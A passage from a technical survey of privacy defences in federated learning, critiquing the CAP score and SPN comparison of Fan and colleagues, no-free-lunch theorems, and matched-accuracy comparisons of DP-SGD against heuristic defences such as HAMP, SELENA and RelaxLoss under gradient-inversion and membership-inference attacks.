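| Soteria | 12.2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| CENSOR | 12.5 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 14.4 |

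Soteria protects at least as well as CENSOR against the first two attacks. But GIFD, which uses an image generator, recovers almost as much from Soteria as from no defence. Clipping and pruning both appear to increase leakage under the first attack, which suggests that the undefended score for that attack is too low or that ten images are too few.

The worst-case column gives only lower limits on leakage, since a stronger attack could raise any of its figures. It also covers only the first round of training, when CENSOR is switched on.

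## Accuracy and privacy in one curve and one score: the 2020 comparison

A worst-case leakage score doesn't measure the accuracy of each scheme's model. In 2020, Fan and colleagues tried to report leakage and accuracy together. They tested added noise, selective sharing and their own scheme against reconstruction, label recovery and participant tracing, and gave each scheme a single score that later papers have reused. On CIFAR-10, their own scheme came first in every test. Much of that lead comes from how the score averages accuracy, and the rest depends on the attacker not knowing how the scheme works.

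### The setup

Ten simulated participants held equal shares of the training images. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer for 300 rounds, using batches of 32. The attacker was an honest-but-curious participant.

The noise scheme added Gaussian noise to the gradients at scales of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 selective-sharing scheme, participants shared 5% or 30% of the gradient entries and added noise at the same five scales. Fan and colleagues ran their own scheme, the secret polarization network (SPN), at eight settings between 0.0001 and 0.5.

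All three attacks began by running the gradient-matching search of Zhu and colleagues on gradients computed from 1, 4 and 8 images. The score for reconstruction is the relative error, the score for label recovery is the share of labels the search got wrong, and the score for participant tracing is the share of images it attributed to the wrong participant. On all three measures, a higher score means less leakage.

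### How the secret polarization network works

A network with SPN has one feature extractor and two heads. Participants share the extractor and the public head, which is the usual last layer and outputs class probabilities. Each participant keeps the private head, a second fully connected layer with 64 outputs, to itself.

Each participant also gives every class a random code of 64 signs, each +1 or −1. Training pushes the private head's outputs towards the signs in the code for the image's class. If an output is v and its code sign is t, the penalty is max(m − v·t, 0), where m is a margin of at least 1. Suppose m = 1, the code starts (+1, −1, +1) and the first three outputs are 1.5, −0.2 and −0.4. The first output has the right sign and is larger than the margin, so its penalty is 0. The second has the right sign but its size is below the margin, so its penalty is 0.8. The third has the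 wrong sign, so its penalty is 1.4.

The participant trains on the ordinary loss plus α times the total penalty, where α ranges from 0.0001 to 0.5. The extractor's gradient is then the ordinary gradient plus a second part from the private head. An attacker without that head can't compute the second part, so that part disturbs the attacker's search much as noise would. But because it comes from a task that helps to separate the classes, it should reduce accuracy less than random noise would.

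Fan and colleagues say the two parts of the gradient are strongly correlated, but the cosine similarities they list are between −0.003 and 0.19. These are weak, since 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### The curve and the score

Fan and colleagues put different schemes on one axis by dividing the length of the original gradient by the length of the change each scheme makes to it. A ratio of 1,000 means the scheme barely alters the gradient, and a ratio below 1 means the change is longer than the gradient. They plot accuracy and attack error against this ratio on a logarithmic scale and call the result a privacy-preserving characteristic (PPC) curve. A good scheme keeps both accuracy and attack error high.

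They divide the curves into three regions and give example reconstructions for each. For CIFAR-10, the averages are:

| Region of the curve | Gradient length divided by length of the change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Red, where images leak | 1,106 | 0.48 |
| White, in between | 18 | 1.05 |
| Green, where the change is longer than the gradient | 0.36 | 1.05 |

An all-black reconstruction has a relative error of 1, and a uniform grey one has an error of about 0.37 on a typical photograph, so the error stops being informative well before it reaches 1. The red region's average error of 0.48 is worse than the grey image's because the region includes failures, such as a frog on a plain white background, alongside nearly perfect reconstructions.

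The calibrated averaged performance (CAP) reduces a curve to one number by multiplying the model's accuracy by the attack's error at each setting and averaging the products. If a scheme has accuracy 0.70 and error 1.0 at one setting, and accuracy 0.60 and error 1.1 at another, the products are 0.70 and 0.66, and the CAP is 0.68.

The CAP scores for CIFAR-10 are below. Each cell gives the scores for attack batches of 1, 4 and 8 images.

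| Attack | Noise | 30% shared, plus noise | 5% shared, plus noise | SPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.57, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 |
| Label recovery | 0.00, 0.45, 0.47 | 0.00, 0.43, 0.49 | 0.00, 0.37, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.50, 0.55 |
| Participant tracing | 0.42, 0.57, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 |

SPN also won all nine tests on CIFAR-100. It did less well on MNIST:

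| Attack | Noise | 30% shared, plus noise | 5% shared, plus noise | SPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.38, 3.83, 3.69 | 4.04, 4.65, 3.91 | 4.42, 3.62, 4.13 | 4.30, 3.72, 4.33 |
| Label recovery | 0.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.37, 0.72, 0.77 | 0.37, 0.73, 0.81 |
| Participant tracing | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 |

Here SPN won only three of the nine tests outright. It came last in the test of tracing from single images, as it did on SVHN, the house-number images. For reconstruction from four images, it scored lower than both noise alone and 30% sharing.

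The MNIST reconstruction scores are a poor measure of privacy, because relative error is misleading for mostly black images. If an attacker returned a black image every time, a scheme with 98% accuracy would get a CAP of 0.98. Scores between 3.4 and 4.7 mean that the average reconstruction had several times the error of a black image, so the ranking mostly reflects how far failed searches overshot.

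### Where SPN's lead comes from

CAP combines accuracy and privacy in one score, but Fan and colleagues also list the accuracy of every model, so we can separate the two. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are below. SPN's setting is α, so the schemes in a row are not matched in strength.

| Setting | Noise | 30% shared, plus noise | 5% shared, plus noise | SPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
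| 0.1 | 58.1% | 56.7% | 51.8% | 69.0% |
| 0.01 | 68.5% | 67.8% | 60.8% | 69.7% |
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| 0.0001 | 70.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% |

SPN's other settings, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, gave 69.0%, 68.1% and 65.9%.

Dividing a scheme's CAP by its mean accuracy gives the attack's average error, weighted by accuracy. For attacks on eight images, the results are:

| Scheme | Mean accuracy | Reconstruction error | Wrong labels | Wrong participants |
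|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61.8% | 1.02 | 76% | 94% |
| 30% shared, plus noise | 60.1% | 1.01 | 81% | 90% |
| 5% shared, plus noise | 53.5% | 1.03 | 82% | 93% |
| SPN | 68.6% | 1.02 | 80% | 93% |

The attacks did almost equally badly against all four schemes. Reconstructions were about as far from the originals as a black image, and tracing was no better than guessing among ten participants, which is wrong 90% of the time. SPN's higher CAP for reconstruction and tracing at this batch size comes entirely from its higher mean accuracy. On MNIST, where every scheme was accurate at most settings, SPN had no such accuracy advantage to raise its CAP.

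The mean accuracy depends on which settings the researchers averaged. At a noise level of 0.5, the model is only 42.1% accurate, too inaccurate to be useful, but this setting makes up a fifth of the average behind the noise scheme's score. Leaving it out raises the mean accuracy to 66.8%. If the attack's error is about 1.02 at every setting, the noise scheme's CAP then rises from 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for SPN.

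For single images, the average reconstruction error was 0.92 for noise and 1.01 for SPN, and tracing was wrong 68% of the time for noise and 87% for SPN. This comparison of leakage is uneven, because five of SPN's eight settings are 0.1 or higher, compared with two of the noise scheme's five, so SPN's average gives more weight to its strongest protection. SPN does have the merit that strong settings hardly reduce its accuracy.

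### Three schemes at 68% accuracy

Comparing the schemes at similar accuracy avoids the averaging. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 gives 68.5% accuracy, 30% sharing with the same noise gives 67.8%, and SPN at 0.3 gives 68.1%. These gaps are too small to matter, since in the same table 5% sharing is 2.7 points more accurate with noise of 0.01 than with noise of 0.0001, although more noise would normally lower accuracy.

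Fan and colleagues do not list the attack error at each setting, but they place both noise of 0.1 and SPN at 0.1 at a ratio of about 1. If the change to the gradient grows in proportion to the setting, noise of 0.01 has a ratio of about 10 and SPN at 0.3 has a ratio of about 0.3. That would put noise alone in the white region and SPN in the green region. The example images in both regions have an average error of 1.05. Sharing only 30% of the entries changes the gradient more than noise alone does, so it would also be well away from the red region. By this measure, the attack fails against all three schemes, and the curves are no basis for preferring one.

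Labels are the exception, because the search recovered practically every label from the gradient of a single image, under noise and under 30% sharing, at every noise scale. SPN's CAP of 0.24 corresponds to an average of about 35% wrong labels across its settings.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't hide the label of a single image because the last layer has 768 weights for each class, and their gradients all carry the same evidence about the label. Suppose each of the 768 features is 0.5 and the untrained model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. Each weight gradient for that class is then (0.1 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.45. The noise obscures any one of these gradients, but their sum is about −346, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 14.

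SPN does not protect against this calculation either. The private head's penalties don't depend on the public head, so they add nothing to its gradient. For a single image, the sign rule of Zhao and colleagues would still recover the label from that gradient. The 35% error therefore reflects a weakness in the joint search, and the one clear difference between the schemes at 68% disappears against a better attack.

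### An attacker who knows about the private head

According to a comment in the published attack algorithm, the attacker doesn't know the private term exists. The attack is static and searches for an image whose ordinary gradient matches the received gradient, which includes the private term's contribution. SPN is the only scheme in the comparison whose protection relies on the attacker not accounting for structure in the change to the gradient.

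An adaptive attacker can get around SPN in at least two ways. One uses the public head's gradient, which SPN doesn't change. For a single image, dividing the head's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives the 768 features exactly, and the attacker can then search for an image that produces them.

An attacker can also estimate the private part, which affects the extractor's gradient only through 768 numbers, the rates at which the total penalty changes with each feature. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could search for these numbers together with the 3,072 pixel values, 3,840 unknowns in all. The extractor's gradient has 11,748 entries, about three times as many. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the search succeeds. But Fan and colleagues tested neither attack, so their results can't show that SPN protects images at any accuracy.

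### The models that were attacked and the noise that was added

The accuracy figures come from models trained for 300 rounds, while the attacks used randomly initialised models. Each product in CAP therefore combines results from two different models. Attacking an untrained network is often a reasonable way to favour the attacker, but here it probably favours SPN as well.

The gradient shrinks as training proceeds, so noise of a fixed size becomes larger relative to it. SPN's protection, by contrast, can weaken. Once all 64 private outputs for an image clear the margin, every penalty is zero, so the private head has no effect and the participant sends the ordinary gradient. The test was run at random initialisation, when few images clear the margin, so it measured SPN close to its strongest.

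For the differential privacy (DP) baseline, Fan and colleagues used an existing implementation of DP-SGD but disabled gradient clipping, so none of the five noise scales has a finite ε. Their conclusion that defences of this kind remain vulnerable "despite the theoretical privacy guarantee" goes too far, since the version they attacked had no guarantee. They did show that small amounts of noise without clipping may not stop reconstruction.

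SPN's extra loss also improves accuracy. In separate tests on larger networks with evenly divided data, adding SPN to FedAvg raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A participant could train with the same extra loss and also add noise, which would show how much of SPN's advantage comes from protecting the gradient with little loss of accuracy and how much comes from better training.

### Does noise longer than the gradient guarantee failure?

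Fan and colleagues say that reconstruction must fail in the green region. They start from the division attack on a fully connected layer, written as a system of linear equations, B·x = W, where x is the input, B holds the bias gradients and W holds the weight gradients. A defence changes the gradients to B + E_B and W + E_W, and the attacker solves the altered system to get an estimate x*.

Their theorem says that if ‖B⁻¹·E_B‖ < 1, the relative error is at most

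κ(B) / (1 − ‖B⁻¹·E_B‖) · (‖E_B‖/‖B‖ + ‖E_W‖/‖W‖).

The condition number κ(B) measures how strongly the system magnifies errors, and has a minimum of 1. For the earlier input x = (2, −1, 3), the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are (1, −0.5, 1.5). If the defence changes only the bias gradient, from 0.5 to 0.55, ‖B⁻¹·E_B‖ is 0.1, κ is 1 and the bound is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. The attacker recovers (1.82, −0.91, 2.73), which is off by 9%.

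Fan and colleagues then treat the condition as necessary. They correctly state that a change with ‖E_B‖ > ‖B‖ makes ‖B⁻¹·E_B‖ larger than 1, but they wrongly conclude that this guarantees reconstruction will fail. When the condition fails, the theorem gives no upper limit on the error, but the error need not be large.

Multiplying every gradient by 4 is a counterexample. The participant sends a bias gradient of 2 and weight gradients of (4, −2, 6). The bias gradient has changed by 1.5, three times its original value, so this defence is deep in the green region. The attacker still recovers the input (2, −1, 3) exactly by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. Geiping and colleagues' search would also be unaffected, because it compares only gradient directions.

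Rescaling is an artificial defence, but the error matters for realistic ones too. The label calculation above shows how an attacker can combine many entries to average out random noise, even when the noise is larger than any single entry. Unlike random noise, SPN's change has a direction that depends on the same 768 features that the public head reveals. The size of the change matters less than whether the attacker can predict it or average it out.

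### The no-free-lunch theorems

Two years later, researchers including Fan tried to prove that every scheme must trade accuracy against privacy. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, define leakage by how far the shared information moves the attacker's beliefs about the private data. They measure the move by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when beliefs don't change and at most 0.83 when they change completely. Their theorem says

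leakage + C₂ · (loss of accuracy) ≥ C₁,

where C₁ is the leakage without any protection. The proof goes like this:

1. The distance between beliefs obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from the attacker's initial beliefs to the beliefs they would form without protection is C₁. It is at most the leakage under protection plus the distance between protected and unprotected beliefs.
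2. The second distance is at most k·D. D measures how far the protection changes the distribution of the updates, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. The factor k is (e^(2ξ) − 1)/2, where e^ξ is the largest factor by which any update can raise or lower the attacker's probability for any possible data.
3. An assumption ties D to accuracy. It says that the probability of a protected model coming within some margin Δ of the best possible accuracy is at most D/2. A large D then implies a loss of accuracy.

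The third step assumes much of what the theorem is meant to establish. Since D is at most 1, the step requires at least half of all protected models to be clearly worse than the best one. This assumption excludes any scheme that protects the data and usually trains a near-optimal model, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a scheme is impossible.

The limit can also be very weak. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a participant's data has some trait, and an unprotected update makes them 90% sure. Then C₁ is about 0.32. The probability that the trait is absent falls from 50% to 10%, a factor of 5, so k = (25 − 1)/2 = 12. The leakage must be at least 0.32 − 12·D, which reaches zero once D is about 0.027. Noise large enough to matter usually makes D much larger than that. If the attacker is choosing among 10,000 equally likely possibilities and an update can reveal the answer, k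 is about 50 million, and even a tiny change in the updates makes the limit uninformative.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues apply the theorem to noise and to partial sharing. In both cases, the lower bound on leakage rises as the protection weakens. Actual leakage may be higher, so a low bound doesn't show that a scheme is safe. The constant C₂ also depends on the protection mechanism, so the theorem can't be used to rank two schemes.

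Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, consider efficiency loss, such as extra communication, alongside leakage and accuracy loss. They prove that the three, suitably weighted, can't all be close to zero. The theorem needs a second assumption, that protected updates usually require more communication than unprotected ones. They apply it to compression, in which participants send only some of the parameters, but in practice compression normally reduces communication, so the second assumption would fail.

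The accuracy measured under encryption depends on who holds the key. In the first paper, encrypting the updates leaks nothing but loses a lot of accuracy, because the server that evaluates the model has no key and sees only encrypted numbers. In the second, the participants have the key, and Paillier encryption, which lets a server add numbers without decrypting them, loses no accuracy. Secret sharing, which splits each update into pieces that reveal it only when combined, loses none in either paper. Zhang, Kang and colleagues note that the assumption linking D to accuracy doesn't hold for these two methods. The methods require more computation and communication instead, and the theorems don't establish that protection must reduce accuracy.

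### Later uses of CAP, and replacements for it

CAP spread mainly through vertical federated learning, in which organisations hold different features of the same people, such as a bank and a retailer with shared customers. *A Hybrid Self-Supervised Learning Framework for Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) restates the definition of CAP and ranks training methods by it. *Theoretically Principled Federated Learning for Balancing Privacy and Utility* (2023) reports CAP alongside accuracy at several fixed budgets. It states that its Laplace-noise tests are not formal DP releases, a distinction the 2020 comparison blurred.

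The score can mislead even when nobody makes a mistake in the experiments. Consider two schemes, each tested at two settings:

| Scheme | First setting: accuracy, attack error | Second setting: accuracy, attack error | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 1.20 | 0.345 |
| B | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.3275 |

Scheme A has the higher CAP, but B protects much better wherever the model is useful. At an accuracy of 0.90, the attack's error is 0.10 under A and 0.35 under B. A's score comes almost entirely from a setting where the model is wrong half the time. Since relative error has no upper limit, a scheme could even raise its CAP by making its model much less accurate, as long as the attack's reconstruction error grew enough.

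*FedAdOb* (2024) still uses CAP but also plots accuracy against reconstruction error, so readers can compare schemes at a chosen accuracy. It builds on *FedPass* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a vertical federated learning method in which each party scales and shifts its features using private random values called passports. In a vertical test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise and sparse sharing reached at least 90% accuracy with a reconstruction error (mean squared error) of at most 0.06. Raising their error to 0.11 or more reduced accuracy to 70% or less. FedAdOb had at least 91% accuracy and an error of at least 0.12.

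This is clearer than a single score, but the error still needs a reference point. A uniform grey image has an error of 0.04, so an attack with an error of 0.06 may already have failed, and raising the error to 0.12 would then add no protection. CAP scores from this paper also can't be compared with those of Fan and colleagues, who used relative error. A black image has an error of 1 on their scale and perhaps 0.3 on this paper's.

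Other work limits one of the two quantities and optimises the other, instead of multiplying them. *PRIVEE* (2025) maximises the attacker's reconstruction error while limiting the loss of accuracy to a fixed amount, such as 0.01. *A Unified Learn-to-Distort-Data Framework for Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2024) minimises the loss of accuracy while keeping leakage below a threshold.

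Both rules sensibly rank scheme B above scheme A. If accuracy must be at least 0.89, A qualifies only at its first setting, where the attack's error is 0.10, compared with 0.35 for B. If the attack's error must be at least 0.30, A's best accuracy is 0.50 and B's is 0.90.

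## Comparing schemes at the same accuracy

Published tables rarely include settings at which different schemes reach the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues could compare three schemes at about 90% accuracy because they had tried several settings of each. Most researchers have to plan how to match accuracies before they train any models.

### The procedure

Suppose an undefended model reaches 91% test accuracy. A matched comparison then goes like this:

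1. The researchers fix two or three target accuracies, such as 90%, 88% and 85%. The highest should be close to the undefended accuracy, because few people will deploy a model that is much worse than one they could train without protection.
2. They train each scheme at a range of protection strengths and spend equal effort on its other settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. They judge the results on validation images, which they keep out of both the training and test sets.
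3. For each scheme and target, they take the most private setting that reaches the target.
4. They train several new models at that setting and measure their test accuracy.
5. They attack every scheme with the same set of attacks, adapted to each defence, and keep the strongest result.
6. They report accuracy and leakage at each target, with the spread over runs.

Equal tuning effort can mean trying the same number of settings or using the same computing time. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang measured 9,349 seconds per training epoch for the defence Soteria, compared with 84 for undefended training. Trying 20 settings of each would take about 110 times as much computing time for Soteria as for undefended training, so researchers should say which measure of effort they used.

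Step 3 requires ordering settings by privacy. That is easy when a scheme has one parameter, such as the share of entries pruned. DP-SGD has several, and ε does not reliably order its settings by privacy. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) studied language models fine-tuned at a fixed ε, and its regressions linked measured leakage to the learning rate and the amount of training. If two settings reach the target accuracy with a similar ε, researchers should attack both. They should then train new models with the chosen setting and attack those for the final figure, because the lower of two noisy measurements is probably low partly by chance.

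Schemes should be compared at several accuracy targets because the one that leaks least at 88% may leak more than another at 92%. The spread across runs matters because small gaps are often noise. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so a gap of less than half a point could easily be chance. Leakage varies too. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) averages its attack curves over 32 repetitions and prints the mean test accuracy above each plot. It also includes a run with clipping but no noise, which helps to separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

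### Reading between measured settings

Two schemes rarely reach the same accuracy, so researchers sometimes estimate leakage by interpolating between two measured settings. Ren and Zhang's own defence, NODE, adds noise perpendicular to the gradient and fixes the cosine similarity between the true and shared gradients at a value α. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SSIM of reconstructions by CI-Net, an attack that uses a generator network.

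| α | Test accuracy | SSIM under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 91.23% | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 90.74% | 0.561 |
| 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 89.31% | 0.079 |

In the same experiments, pruning 90% of the gradient entries gave 89.66% accuracy, which is 35% of the way from NODE's accuracy at α = 0.1 to its accuracy at α = 0.2. Linear interpolation between those two settings gives NODE an SSIM of about 0.14 at the same accuracy (0.079 + 0.35 × 0.163). Pruning had an SSIM of 0.85 under the same attack.

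Linear interpolation works badly over wide gaps between measured settings. If Ren and Zhang had measured only α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, it would give an SSIM of 0.41 at 90.30% accuracy, where the measured value is 0.24. It is safer to train one more model at an intermediate setting. Extending the line past the last measured setting is a guess.

Badiya and colleagues ran full federated training on unevenly divided data at several strengths of clipping and noise, and plotted test accuracy and PSNR for each. A reader can use these plots to find the leakage at a given accuracy, although a second scheme would need its own curve from the same set-up. Badiya and colleagues also ran PEFTLeak, the attack that relies on tampered weights. As training changed those weights, the attack recovered nothing and the model's accuracy collapsed. Such a loss of accuracy is easy to notice, so the comparison should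 also include the attacked model's accuracy.

### When a scheme never reaches the target

Some schemes cannot reach a target accuracy at any setting. Before reporting this, researchers should check that they searched a wide enough range of settings. The table should then mark the target as unreached and give the scheme's best accuracy. The scheme's leakage at a lower accuracy does not belong beside the others' results, but the researchers can add a lower target that every scheme reaches.

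*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) illustrates the last point. It tests a "shield" that protects selected vulnerable images by changing the training data. On CIFAR-10, the shield kept accuracy at 90%, the same as with no defence, and cut the membership attacker's advantage on those images from 0.55 to 0.11. DP-SGD's accuracy was far lower.

| DP-SGD budget | Test accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
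|---|---|---|
| ε = 64 | 68% | 0.31 |
| ε = 16 | 62% | 0.23 |
| ε = 8 | 57% | 0.21 |
| ε = 4 | 51% | 0.24 |
| ε = 1 | 30% | 0.27 |

No row reaches 90%, but the sweep stops at ε = 64. Aerni and colleagues needed an ε of more than 3,000 to reach 88% on the same images with a different network, so a match may exist at a much larger ε. The experiment also used DP-SGD settings tuned only at ε = 8 for every budget, which probably lowered accuracy at the others. Advantage rises again below ε = 8, although adding noise should not increase leakage, so differences of a few hundredths are probably random variation.

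As a control, the same experiment included a model with DP-SGD's network design and training recipe but no privacy guarantee. Its advantage was 0.37, so part of the drop from 0.55 came from the design and recipe. The paper does not claim that the shield beats DP-SGD in every respect.

### The privacy cost of tuning

The trainer uses the private data to choose settings, so the choice can leak information about that data. Suppose a model trained with a learning rate of 4 classifies one more validation image correctly than a model trained with a rate of 2, but would do worse if one patient's record were missing from the training set. Anyone who learns that the trainer chose 4 gains evidence that the record was in the set.

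If 20 trial runs each have an ε of 1, adding the budgets gives 20, but more careful analysis gives much less. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) cites a 2019 result of Liu and Talwar showing that a search over a random number of settings satisfies (3ε, 0)-DP if each run satisfies (ε, 0)-DP, which would make the total here 3. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise puts the privacy loss from fitting and selecting among several private models at as little as two to three times that of one model.

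The other approach is to have fewer settings to tune. Automatic clipping removes the clipping length from the search, and *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization* tries to do the same for the learning rate. *DC-SGD* (2025) sets the clipping length from the estimated distribution of gradient lengths, and it reports accuracy both with and without counting the search against the privacy budget. Methods with fewer settings look better when the search is counted. *DC-SGD* notes that most existing work leaves it out, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* recommends including it.

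Tuning a scheme on private data can leak information in the same way even if the scheme has no ε to account for it. Standard membership tests miss this leakage because researchers train all the shadow models with the same settings. Researchers comparing schemes should therefore report how many settings they tried for each one and whether any reported ε covers the search.

### Five defences against DP-SGD

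Aerni and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind, on CIFAR-10 in 2024. They took five defences with no formal privacy guarantee and tuned any privacy settings they had for the most protection at 88% accuracy or more. They then did the same with DP-SGD. The evaluations that had introduced or supported the five defences included no DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy.

For each defence, 64 models were trained, each on the same 49,500 images plus its own random half of 500 test records. Each model was then attacked using the other 63 as shadow models. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The standard test applies the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to ordinary images. The stronger test uses an attack and test records (canaries) that are both adapted to the defence.

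| Defence | What it does | Test accuracy | Standard test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for less confident answers and randomises the confidence scores it returns | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR | Learns features without labels, then trains a small classifier on them | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo | Same idea, different training method | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
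| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a threshold | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images labelled by a private model | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | Teaches the final model about each image using only models that never saw it | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Clips and adds noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | Clips and adds less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
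| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | Clips and adds still less noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | – | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

Canaries alone raised the measured leakage by a factor of 2 to more than 50. They also changed the ranking of the five schemes. DFKD looked the most private in the standard test but was second worst in the stronger one.

Each defence needed its own attack or its own canaries. HAMP hides the confidence scores that LiRA relies on, so Aerni and colleagues used only the predicted labels. They queried the model with 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and trained a simple classifier on which copies the model labelled correctly. This attack probably still understates the leakage, because LiRA scored more than twice as high when they removed HAMP's randomisation step.

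Mislabelled images make poor canaries for self-supervised models, so Aerni and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and measured how similar the network's features were for two altered copies of the same image. The features tend to be more similar for training images. SELENA was vulnerable when the training data contained a mislabelled image and a near-duplicate of it. SELENA teaches its final model about the near-duplicate using models that weren't trained on it, but some of those models were trained on the mislabelled image. They tend to give the near-duplicate the same wrong label, which the final model then learns. SELENA's creators had considered such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

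DP-SGD is closely matched in accuracy with four of the other models, at near 88%. The attack identified 2.7% of canaries in the DP-SGD model, about a tenth of the 28.5% it identified under HAMP, the best of the five other defences. At 91.1% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked at least 5.5 times less than DFKD and SELENA, the two defences with similar accuracy.

However, SELENA's "similar" accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that DP-SGD model's, and leakage rises steeply with accuracy in this range. When Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%, its leakage rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. At 91.8%, DP-SGD still leaked slightly less than DFKD, but SELENA was more accurate than DP-SGD and leaked less. Near the top of the range, a half-point mismatch in accuracy can affect leakage more than the choice of scheme.

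SELENA's 52.7% also depends on the test setup. Aerni and colleagues put each near-duplicate in only half of the training sets, so the attack could succeed at most about half the time. With the duplicates in every training set, the attack identified 99.7% of the canaries. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no scheme can protect the most exposed images at about 92% accuracy without public data. They cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that a classifier has to memorise some labels to reach the best possible accuracy when data contain many rare cases.

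### How noise without a useful guarantee can win

The DP-SGD model at 88% accuracy has an ε of about 3,558, and the one at 91% has an ε of about 180 million. Both guarantees are vacuous, since they would hold even if an attacker could identify every member at any measurable false positive rate.

Yet the two models received the same level of noise on each entry of the averaged gradient. The first used σ = 0.2 with batches of 2,048, and the second used σ = 0.00625 with batches of 64, so σ divided by the batch size is about 0.0001 for both. Their ε values differ enormously because the guarantee assumes an attacker who sees every step and knows all the other records. With C = 1 and σ = 0.00625, one image can shift the sum by up to 160 times the noise's standard deviation in that direction, which an attacker who knew the rest of the batch would easily detect.

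The attacker in this experiment had only the finished model, after about 12,500 steps had mixed the image's influence with that of the other training images. Clipping may also help. Suppose 63 images in a batch have gradients of length 0.5 and one mislabelled image has a gradient of length 30. If all the gradients pointed the same way, the mislabelled image would supply almost half of the sum. Clipping to length 1 reduces its share to 3%, which makes it harder for the model to memorise one odd example. The 91% model was also trained for only 16 passes over the data, compared with 200 for the undefended model.

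Aerni and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Their DP-SGD models also used a different kind of normalisation, eight altered copies of every image, and weights averaged over training. Undefended training used none of these, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much the noise contributes.

The main objection to this use of DP-SGD is that it gives up the guarantee, which is the reason for choosing DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues answer that the five rivals have no guarantee either. They compare the choice to everyday cryptography, where people rely on AES and SHA-3 without a proof of security because the provable alternatives are much slower. A team that uses DP-SGD can also use the same software when it needs strong guarantees.

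*Robust Privacy* (2026) agrees that matched comparisons with non-DP defences tend to use very large values of ε, but concludes that training noise cannot provide both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy budget on such tasks, so some of the protection has to act when the model answers queries. Under both positions, DP-SGD remains the baseline that a new heuristic defence should beat, but neither position supports advertising a model trained at such a large ε as differentially private.

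### What carries over to shared gradients

The attacks in this test used the finished model or, for self-supervised learning, its feature extractor. The 2.7% and 9.5% figures therefore do not apply to a curious server in federated learning, which sees the updates themselves. Zhu and colleagues' reconstructions still succeeded at a noise scale of 0.0001 per entry, although they did not clip their gradients. *AEGIS* (2026) found that even large noise did not stop an algebraic attack on gradients from language-model fine-tuning.

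The method of comparison carries over to gradient leakage. Researchers can tune DP-SGD to match the accuracy of a selective-sharing scheme such as HyperFL++, whether or not DP-SGD's ε is meaningful at that setting, and attack the gradients of both. They would report the images that each attack reconstructs best as well as the results on canaries.

### Three comparison tables from 2026

Recent defence papers usually print accuracy and leakage, but often for different runs or for only some of the schemes.

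| Paper | Do the accuracies match? | Is ε given? | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Zhang's control framework | For several schemes, but not for DP | No | Five existing attacks |
| *FedFG* | No accuracy for the DP baselines | No | Two gradient-matching attacks |
| *TIP* | Only an accuracy curve for CIFAR-10 | 5 per participant per round, with no total | Geiping and colleagues' matching and GIFD |

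Ren and Zhang's paper allows the most complete comparison. Three simulated participants trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 and one local step per round. The table ranks the CIFAR-10 results by accuracy. The mean SSIM is over all five attacks, and the highest SSIM comes from whichever attack worked best.

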